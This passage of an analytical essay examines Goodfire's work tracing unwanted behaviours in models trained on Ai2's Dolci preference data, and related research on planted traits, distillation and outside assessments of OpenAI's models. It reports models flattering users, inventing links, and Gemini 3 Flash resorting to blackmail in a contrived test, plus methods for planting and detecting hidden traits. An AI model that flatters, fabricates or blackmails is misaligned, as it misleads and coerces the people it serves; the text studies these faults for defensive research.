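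The model also became better at naming the benchmark a question came from. Bhalla and colleagues worry about this because a model that has learned a benchmark's details may get scores on it that poorly reflect its real ability.

### How much the fixes achieved

The researchers measured invented links by counting the links in the model's answers to questions about sensitive resources. For physics praise and fan fiction, they wrote new prompts based on the clusters and had GPT-5.5 rate the answers from 1 to 7. For benchmark naming, they asked the model where items from known datasets came from and recorded how often it was right.

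| Behavior | Measure | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Best fix | Share of increase undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented links | Number of links | 37 | 412 | 354 | 15% |
| Physics praise | Rating, 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | 44% |
| Fan fiction | Rating, 1 to 7 | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 7% |
| Benchmark naming | Share correct | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 12% |

The last column is calculated the same way as recovery in the formatting tests. For links, it is (412 − 354)/(412 − 37), or about 15%.

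Only the reduction in links was statistically significant, although the reduction in physics praise was proportionally larger. Ratings like these can vary a lot between answers. If their standard deviation were 1.5 and the test had 50 prompts, the drop from 2.18 to 1.80 would be only 1.3 times its standard error, which could easily happen by chance. With 200 prompts, the same drop would be 2.5 times its standard error, and most researchers would count it as real. The fix for physics praise may therefore have worked fairly well, and a larger test could show whether it did. The changes in fan fiction and benchmark naming are so small that they would hardly matter even if they were real.

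The table probably also overstates what the fixes can do, because each row shows the best of several attempts.

An average rating of 2.18 for physics praise could mean slight praise in most answers, or no praise in four-fifths of them and nearly the maximum in the rest. Users would be much more likely to notice the second pattern. For fan fiction, the rating was already 3.26 before DPO, which added only 0.61. Goodfire's June post describes a model that responds enthusiastically to fan fiction requests after DPO, which makes the change sound bigger than it was.

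All these results come from Llama 3.1 8B, which Goodfire trained on Ai2's data. Ai2 writes in its September post that preference training made Olmo more likely to produce the fish stories. That may well be true, since Olmo was trained on the same preference pairs, but the tests don't show it.

The simplest fix was to remove the cluster of pairs that the researchers had identified for each behavior, but two of the four behaviors ended up slightly more common. If those pairs had been the main cause, the behaviors should have declined sharply. In its June post, Goodfire promises that the method "hands you the specific clusters of examples responsible", which is too strong for these four behaviors. A developer can use a cluster to correctly predict that a behavior will increase, even if the cluster contributes little to the increase.

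### Other pairs can teach the same lesson

The prompt-conditioned pipeline compares one kind of prompt with the rest of the dataset, so it finds where the labels favor a behavior most strongly, but they may favor it more weakly in many other places. For example, the chosen response might have more links than the rejected one in 200 pairs about sensitive resources and in 2,000 pairs about software, travel and homework. If a developer removed the 200 pairs, the other 2,000 would still encourage links, and the model might well apply what it learned from them to sensitive topics.

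The DPO loss makes this worse because it gives a pair less weight as the model learns the preference it demonstrates. When many pairs demonstrate the same preference, the model has already learned much of it by the time it reaches the later ones, so they have little effect. If a developer removes some of the pairs, the others have more effect and partly compensate for the missing ones.

A simplified case shows the size of the effect. Let $\beta = 1$, and let $n$ pairs teach a single lesson equally well. Let $m$ be the gap that this lesson has opened between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, and $c$ the amount that one pair would add to the gap at full weight. Each new pair has a weight of $\sigma(-m)$, so

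$$\frac{dm}{dn} = c\,\sigma(-m) = \frac{c}{1 + e^{m}}$$

Starting from $m = 0$, the solution is

$$m + e^{m} = 1 + cn$$

If $cn$ is 10, the gap is about 2.18. Removing half the pairs lowers it to 1.50, a reduction of 31%, and removing a tenth of them lowers it by only 5%. Real pairs affect many behaviors at once and to different degrees, but a filter that finds only some of the relevant pairs should generally reduce the gap by a smaller percentage than the percentage of those pairs it removes.

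This may also help explain why filtering worked for refusals. In that case, the researchers removed up to 5% of the dataset, or about 13,000 pairs, from anywhere in it. A prompt cluster often has only about 260 pairs.

### Lessons from earlier training

Bhalla and colleagues adapted their method to the SFT data, which has no rejected responses, and found a substantially larger cluster of the fan fiction stories than in the preference data. The model had therefore already learned to write them before DPO. Even after they filtered the preference pairs by searching for telltale text patterns, DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write the stories. The researchers suggest that the remaining pairs encouraged something related, such as fan fiction in general, and that this also strengthened the habit learned in SFT.

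Under the reweighting formula for preference training, how often a model shows a behavior after training depends partly on how often it did so after SFT. Suppose a model writes the fish story 60% of the time after SFT and declines otherwise, so the odds of writing it are 1.5 to 1. If unrelated preference pairs make the model less inclined to refuse and quadruple these odds, it will write the story 86% of the time, even if a developer has removed every pair about fish. If the model had written the story only 5% of the time after SFT, the same change would raise the share to only 17%.

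Dolci makes models less likely to refuse, so the model would probably have complied more often with requests for crude stories, regardless of what it learned from the fish pairs.

In *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models seem to come from the combination of pretraining and SFT, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team had expected otherwise, and it cautions against applying the finding to other model families. Later training can still change such properties, since DPO clearly weakened refusals in Goodfire's experiments.

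The SFT explanation doesn't fit all four behaviors. Before DPO, the model produced only 37 links and named the right benchmark 8% of the time, so something in the preference data must have caused most of the increase. For links, the most likely cause is that other preference pairs also encourage them. For benchmark naming, the model may have already learned many of the answers in pretraining, and DPO may only have made it more likely to guess. Researchers could check this by comparing how often the model declines to name a benchmark, and how often it names a wrong one, before and after DPO.

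### Flattery and playfulness

Bhalla and colleagues also say these behaviors persisted because they combine several concepts. Praise for a speculative physics idea, for example, involves physics, speculation and flattery. A fix based on a score for flattery would also discourage deserved compliments, and one based on physics would affect every physics answer. The researchers expected this to make the behaviors hard to change, and the weak results fit that explanation. But the results would look much the same if the fixes had failed because too many other pairs taught the same behavior.

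The researchers have better evidence for another explanation, that Dolci contains too little flattery for a fix to work with. Goodfire had expected DPO to make the model more sycophantic in general, meaning more inclined to flatter people and agree with them. On a set of sycophancy benchmarks, however, the model already scored high after SFT, and DPO changed the score only slightly. When the researchers searched Dolci, including with a probe for sycophancy, they found little clear flattery outside the physics cluster. (The paper is inconsistent here, because an appendix describes sycophancy as a trait that emerges naturally from ordinary DPO.)

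Goodfire then used reward shaping to discourage sycophancy. As the correction got stronger, sycophancy fell to roughly its level before DPO, then stayed there even when the correction was strong enough to reduce capability.

The offset in reward shaping explains this, because it is proportional to the difference between the two responses' scores. If neither response in a pair flatters the user, the difference is mostly noise, perhaps 0.05. With $\lambda = 2$, the offset is 0.1, and the pair's initial weight falls only from 0.5 to 0.475. With $\lambda = 100$, the offset is 5, and the weight falls to 0.007. The model then learns almost nothing from the pair, which might have taught it something useful about math.

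A poor detector could have caused the same failure, but the researchers' sycophancy detector worked well in a test on 200 held-out prompts, with an F1 score of 0.97. That test used synthetic examples, which are probably more blatant than the flattery in Dolci. Still, the result makes a shortage of sycophantic examples in the dataset the more likely cause.

For comparison, Bhalla and colleagues tried to make the model more playful. They built a direction for playfulness from the SFT model's activations and applied reward shaping to every preference pair. Claude Opus 4.7 then compared the new model's answers to 100 prompts with the ordinary DPO model's answers, using five samples from each model, and rated the increase in playfulness from 0 to 4. The prompts included questions such as what dogs dream about and whether pineapple belongs on pizza.

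As the correction got stronger, the model became steadily more playful but did worse on other tasks. Its average score on the 17 OLMES tasks fell by 0.3 percentage points at a strength of 1 and by 10.7 at a strength of 32. On a set of logic puzzles where the ordinary model solved 25.5%, the most playful model solved almost none. The highest playfulness ratings are also a little misleading, because a model can keep its playful tone even when its answers have stopped making sense, so the researchers had the judge rate coherence separately.

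They had more success with the poetic tone applied only to creative writing. At strengths from 1 to 64, the average capability score stayed between 0.9 points below and 0.3 points above that of ordinary DPO. This is useful evidence about physics praise because it shows that reward shaping can change a trait in one context without much damage elsewhere. However, the creative-writing set had about 6,400 pairs, roughly 25 times as many as a typical prompt cluster.

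These tests aren't directly comparable, because the researchers were trying to reduce sycophancy but increase the other two traits. Almost any two chat responses differ somewhat in playfulness, so a developer who wants more of it can give extra weight to pairs in which the chosen response is more playful. To test whether the amount of data explains the difference, the researchers could add a few thousand physics pairs in which a factual answer is chosen over a flattering one, then try the same fix again.

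### Replacing answers instead of dropping them

Other researchers have found that removing examples can fail to eliminate a behavior, including in SFT. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal update from June 2026, examines three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model expressed negative emotion when someone repeatedly told it that it was wrong. It often doubted that the year was 2026 when asked to summarize documents from that year. It also resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

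To find the source of these traits, the researchers compared Gemini's training with that of Olmo 3, which didn't show them. They trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on different sets of answers to the same 10,000 prompts, chosen at random from Olmo's SFT data. One set was the original answers from that data, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written. Another came from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The model still blackmailed people and doubted the date when trained on Gemini's answers, but largely didn't when trained on Olmo's original answers to the same prompts, so the answers must have made the difference. Negative emotion, by contrast, declined when the researchers switched from Gemini's own SFT prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher hardly affected it.

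The researchers then looked for the answers that mattered. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, the answer from Gemini or the one from Olmo's data mentioned a date. They tried several treatments of these cases:

| The 734 cases that mention dates | All other cases | Does the trained model doubt the date? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Yes |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | No |
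| Dropped | Gemini's answers | Yes |

Removing these prompts had almost no effect on the behavior, but giving them different answers eliminated it. The same was true of blackmail and 540 cases that involved role-play.

After the researchers removed the examples about dates, the model had to generalize from the other Gemini answers to handle dates. The researchers describe this as related behavior filling the gap, but they don't know how it happens. The remaining answers may contain milder versions of the behavior that the filter missed, or they may all be typical of a kind of assistant that also doubts the date. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's gave the model hundreds of examples of what to do instead.

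Some behaviors also seem to have many causes, each sufficient on its own. Using Gemini's answers for 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total, made blackmail more common. Researchers at Google DeepMind point out that most methods for tracing behavior to training data estimate the effect of removing a few examples. If any large enough part of the data can produce the behavior, removing a few examples won't change it, and no short list of examples can account for it.

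These results are preliminary, and Olmo may avoid blackmail partly because it rarely notices the opportunity. The results also concern SFT, where the model imitates answers, while Goodfire's fixes changed DPO. But the main finding fits what Goodfire's researchers had seen in OLMo 2. There, swapping the labels on suspicious preference pairs so that they favored refusal reduced harmful behavior more than removing the pairs did.

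The finding also matters for fixing the fish stories. If the larger cluster in the SFT data is to blame, keeping its prompts and replacing the stories with better answers would probably be more effective than deleting the cluster and training the model again. Deleting it could easily fail for the same reason that deleting the cases about dates did, because the rest of the data would still teach the model to go along with odd creative requests.

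### Traits that no single example shows

Goodfire could read the fish stories, but traits can be much harder to see when they pass between models through distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. Conmy's *Open distillation of hereditary traits* reproduces this with openly available models. One possible teacher is Google's Gemma 3 27B, which often expresses negative emotion. Blackmail and political censorship can also pass from teacher to student, sometimes even after researchers remove every document that obviously shows the trait.

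In *GhostBusters*, published on 26 November 2026, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied the problem under more controlled conditions. They used datasets from an earlier project, Phantom Transfer, in which one set of teacher answers carries a planted trait and another is clean. Because they knew what the trait was, they could check whether a method found it. Their method, GradDiff, identified the trait without being given a description of it.

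Rosser and colleagues note that when a behavior is obvious from the documents, a simple approach such as having a language model judge each one can work well. Finding a trait is harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the whole dataset, but their result suggests that researchers can sometimes do it even then. In Dolci, though, nobody knows which traits the data contains, and a method that finds one planted trait may do worse when a dataset contains hundreds.

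Dolci may well contain traits inherited from Qwen3 32B, which wrote many of the chosen responses. If the model's tendency to include links or flatter users comes partly from Qwen's general style, no cluster would contain more than a small part of the cause.

### Rewriting the data

Goodfire acknowledges in its June post that its fixes only partly worked for the links and the physics praise. It calls finding better fixes for such context-specific behavior one of its most urgent tasks. It plans to rewrite the problematic examples and use its prediction method to check what a model would learn from the new versions before any training. For invented links, it also suggests reinforcement learning with a reward based on the model's internal signs of hallucination.

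Google DeepMind's results are a good reason to try rewriting examples, which also lets a developer keep the useful parts. A chosen response about a sensitive topic could keep its advice and lose the false links, whereas a filter would remove both. A fix that discourages all links would also suppress real ones, and the test Bhalla and colleagues used would count that as a success.

Rewriting a cluster of 260 pairs may not be enough if thousands of other pairs reinforce the same habit. The developer might have to write many more examples, or rewrite the SFT data as well, and would then have to check whether the new answers had introduced other unwanted habits.

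## What did Ai2's open release make possible?

Outside researchers can only rewrite training examples they have access to, and most companies keep theirs private. Goodfire had access because Ai2 published the data, checkpoints and recipes behind Olmo 3. Some of these materials would have been much harder to replace than others:

| What Ai2 released | What Goodfire used it for | What Goodfire could have done without it |
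|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | Predicting behaviors, ranking examples, all the fixes | Study some other dataset |
| SFT answers | Preparing Llama 3.1 8B for DPO, finding the larger cluster of fish stories | Start from a model with different earlier training |
| Olmo's SFT checkpoints | Starting DPO, computing Olmo's refusal directions | Run SFT on Olmo itself |
| DPO recipe | Retraining with one change | Guess the settings |
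| OLMES | Measuring capability | Use other benchmarks |

### If Ai2 had released only the finished model

With only the final weights of Olmo 3 Instruct, Goodfire could still have trained an SAE, computed a refusal direction and run safety benchmarks. But the benchmarks wouldn't have shown that DPO had weakened refusals. A model that gives harmful responses 13.2% of the time looks the same whether the rate before DPO was 12% or 30%. Many developers also publish the base model, but comparing it with the finished model would show only the combined effect of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

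With only the checkpoints from before and after DPO, researchers could find out which behaviors it had changed, but they couldn't look up the examples that encouraged those changes. They also couldn't predict the changes, filter the preference pairs or apply reward shaping, because these all require the chosen and rejected responses.

Lacking the Olmo checkpoints would have hindered Goodfire much less than lacking the data. Goodfire trained Llama 3.1 8B on Ai2's data and used that model for the prediction tests, the planted traits, the formatting experiments and the four narrow behaviors. In the main text of their paper, Bhalla and colleagues attribute results to Olmo only in the experiments on refusals. Ai2 describes the whole method as using "Olmo's open training pipeline", which is fair if the pipeline includes the data, but the Olmo models had a fairly small part in the study.

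Using Llama strengthened one of Goodfire's conclusions. Llama and Olmo had different pretraining, yet both refused less after DPO on Dolci, so a peculiarity of Olmo's pretraining probably wasn't the cause. But Goodfire lost one advantage of Ai2's release by using Llama, because nobody outside Meta can search Llama's pretraining text. Researchers could search Olmo's to find out whether the model learned to recognize benchmarks during pretraining.

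### What the official checkpoints can still show

Goodfire measured its fixes against its own reruns of DPO rather than Ai2's official DPO models, but the official models are still useful.

Ai2's official 7B model serves as a second run of ordinary DPO that Goodfire did not have to do itself. Suppose the official model gave harmful responses 12.2% of the time on Goodfire's benchmarks, compared with 13.2% for Goodfire's rerun. A fix that lowered the rate by one point would then be unimpressive, since two ordinary runs can differ by that much, but a fall to 1.4% would still be convincing.

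The same test could help explain why Ai2's safety average for the 7B model rose slightly during DPO while Goodfire's fell. If the official model also scored worse on Goodfire's benchmarks after DPO, the choice of benchmarks would be the likely reason. If it didn't, the rerun probably differed from the original in a way that affected the safety results. The test requires only the public checkpoints and the benchmarks, with no training.

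### Other models, datasets and training stages

Filtering and reward shaping reduced harmful responses in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained on two preference datasets. That is a good reason to expect them to work on other models in this size range. However, Ai2 built both datasets, and Goodfire tested its predictions on only one of them. A company whose preference data comes mainly from its users' votes might have quite different problems.

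Goodfire's results also stop at DPO. Ai2 has published the prompts and code for the reinforcement learning that follows, so other researchers could run it on one model with a fix and one without, then compare their refusals. It is hard to guess how much of the fix would last. Ai2's safety average for the 32B model rose slightly during reinforcement learning, but the smallest OLMo 2 model began to comply occasionally with a request it had always refused.

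### How training methods affect interpretability results

Researchers often test interpretability techniques on "model organisms", models in which they have deliberately planted a behavior. They usually make one by training a finished model further on examples of the behavior. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues investigated whether this extra training makes the behavior unrealistically easy to find.

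The researchers trained 61 small models, based on Ai2's OLMo 2 and Google's Gemma 3, with about a billion parameters each. Some of the models gave false information about baking cakes, some favored Italian food, and some mentioned submarines in military contexts. The researchers used seven training methods. In the most realistic one, they built the behavior into OLMo 2's preference data and then repeated its DPO stage. This was possible only because Ai2 had published that data. Goodfire planted its goblins in a similar way, so its test was more realistic than most in this respect.

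A behavior that appears more often is easier to detect, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the models with a given behavior showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the behaviors with four techniques. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right answer an average of about 41% of the time across all the trained models, but only about 11% of the time for those with the behavior built into DPO. Those models were also among the hardest to interpret with activation steering. There was at least one exception to this pattern with a third technique, the logit lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely.

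Behaviors that a model had learned from another model's answers were even harder to find. The activation oracle succeeded about 16% of the time for these student models, and less than 6% of the time when the teacher had learned the behavior through DPO. Olmo learned from the answers of Qwen and other models, so some behaviors it learned from them may also be hard to find in its activations.

These results strengthen the case for publishing training data, because researchers who can't find a behavior in a finished model may still find it in the training examples. They also strengthen the case for publishing checkpoints, because the techniques generally worked better when researchers could compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Outsiders often can't make that comparison with commercial models.

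Szablewski and colleagues' work is less directly relevant to Goodfire's predictions because they were looking for a behavior in a model that had already learned it, whereas Goodfire was looking for differences between responses before DPO. But they found that the ranking of training methods often changed from one behavior to another, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. They also got so little useful signal from SAEs, the basis of Goodfire's predictions, that they left SAEs out of their main results. This is another reason not to assume that Goodfire's predictions would be as accurate for other models. However, the 61 models were much smaller than Goodfire's and had only harmless quirks.

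### Goodfire's work inside OpenAI

Public data can't show what the most capable commercial models learned from private data. To study those models, outside researchers need the developer's permission. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would give limited access to four organizations: Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their task as independently evaluating the alignment of the company's models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

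According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI is offering assessors some of the materials its own researchers use. Depending on the evaluation, these can include checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff. Goodfire will use its own platform to analyze the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. This work is primarily for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish findings.

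Mowshowitz welcomes the help but thinks it looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, and it needn't make the work less useful. A contractor who finds a bad reward signal during training may prevent more harm than an auditor who describes it a year later. But the public has less reason to treat a contractor's findings as an independent assessment of OpenAI.

According to Mowshowitz, Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's attempt to buy it because it thought it could be more valuable on its own, which is some evidence of independence. But OpenAI is also a large client, so Goodfire has an interest in staying on good terms with it. Anthropic, one of Goodfire's backers, is OpenAI's main rival.

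Other critics object to how little the assessors can see. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

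Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI show what such an agreement can allow, though Goodfire's may differ. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, and they may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Readers would then know that some evidence was missing, but they couldn't examine it.

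### Who can check the findings

The three kinds of access allow different things:

| | Finished open-weight model | Ai2's release | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the model's activations | Anyone | Anyone | Assessors, within their agreed scope |
| Read the training data | Only the developer | Anyone | Assessors, if their evaluation needs it |
| Retrain with one change | Only the developer | Anyone with enough computing power | Only with OpenAI's cooperation |
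| Study OpenAI's internal models | No | No | Assessors, for some models |
| Repeat the analysis | Anyone, for tests of the finished model | Anyone with enough computing power | Only people OpenAI admits |

Ai2's release is the only one of the three that lets a skeptic retrain the model without asking permission. For example, another team could run the missing comparison by retraining the model with 13,000 randomly chosen pairs removed. It could also read the pairs Goodfire removed and count how many contain no harmful request. If Goodfire reported that it had traced a problem in an OpenAI model to certain training data, outsiders probably couldn't check the claim.

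To repeat Goodfire's work exactly, a researcher would need Goodfire's SAE, refusal prompts and rewritten goblin answers in addition to the materials Ai2 published. Without them, the researcher would have to make new ones, and the paper's conflicting descriptions of the SAE make it harder to recreate. Similar results from a team that made its own versions would be better evidence than an exact copy, because they wouldn't depend on Goodfire's particular choices.

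Openness also affects whose mistakes become public. Goodfire could publish Dolci's worst examples without negotiating with Ai2 over confidential information. Outsiders can't compare Dolci with the datasets companies keep private, so these examples don't show that Dolci is worse. OpenAI's goblins show that private training signals can have similar faults, but the public learned the cause only because OpenAI chose to explain it.

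Researchers can first test a method on Ai2's models, where others can check the results, and then, under an agreement, use it on models that aren't public. A method that works on Olmo might still fail on OpenAI's models, which are far more capable. Goodfire will also need to adapt its method or use another one to debug OpenAI's reinforcement-learning runs, because they have no ready-made preference pairs.

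### Has Ai2 changed its data?

In its September post, Ai2 presents the problems in Dolci as evidence that openness is valuable. The post mentions no change to Dolci or Olmo in response.

A corrected dataset could also help developers outside Ai2. Bhalla and colleagues describe Dolci as commonly used, so others may have trained models on the same pairs without knowing the behavior those pairs could produce. Because Dolci is public, outside researchers can find its faults, but developers can also pass those faults on to new models.

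If Ai2 revises Dolci, it should keep the original available, since nobody could repeat Goodfire's experiments without it. With both versions, researchers could train the same SFT checkpoint on each and measure whether the revision had restored refusals, removed the invented links or introduced new problems. Before training, they could also run Goodfire's prediction method on the revised pairs, which would test the method on data Goodfire hadn't seen when developing it.
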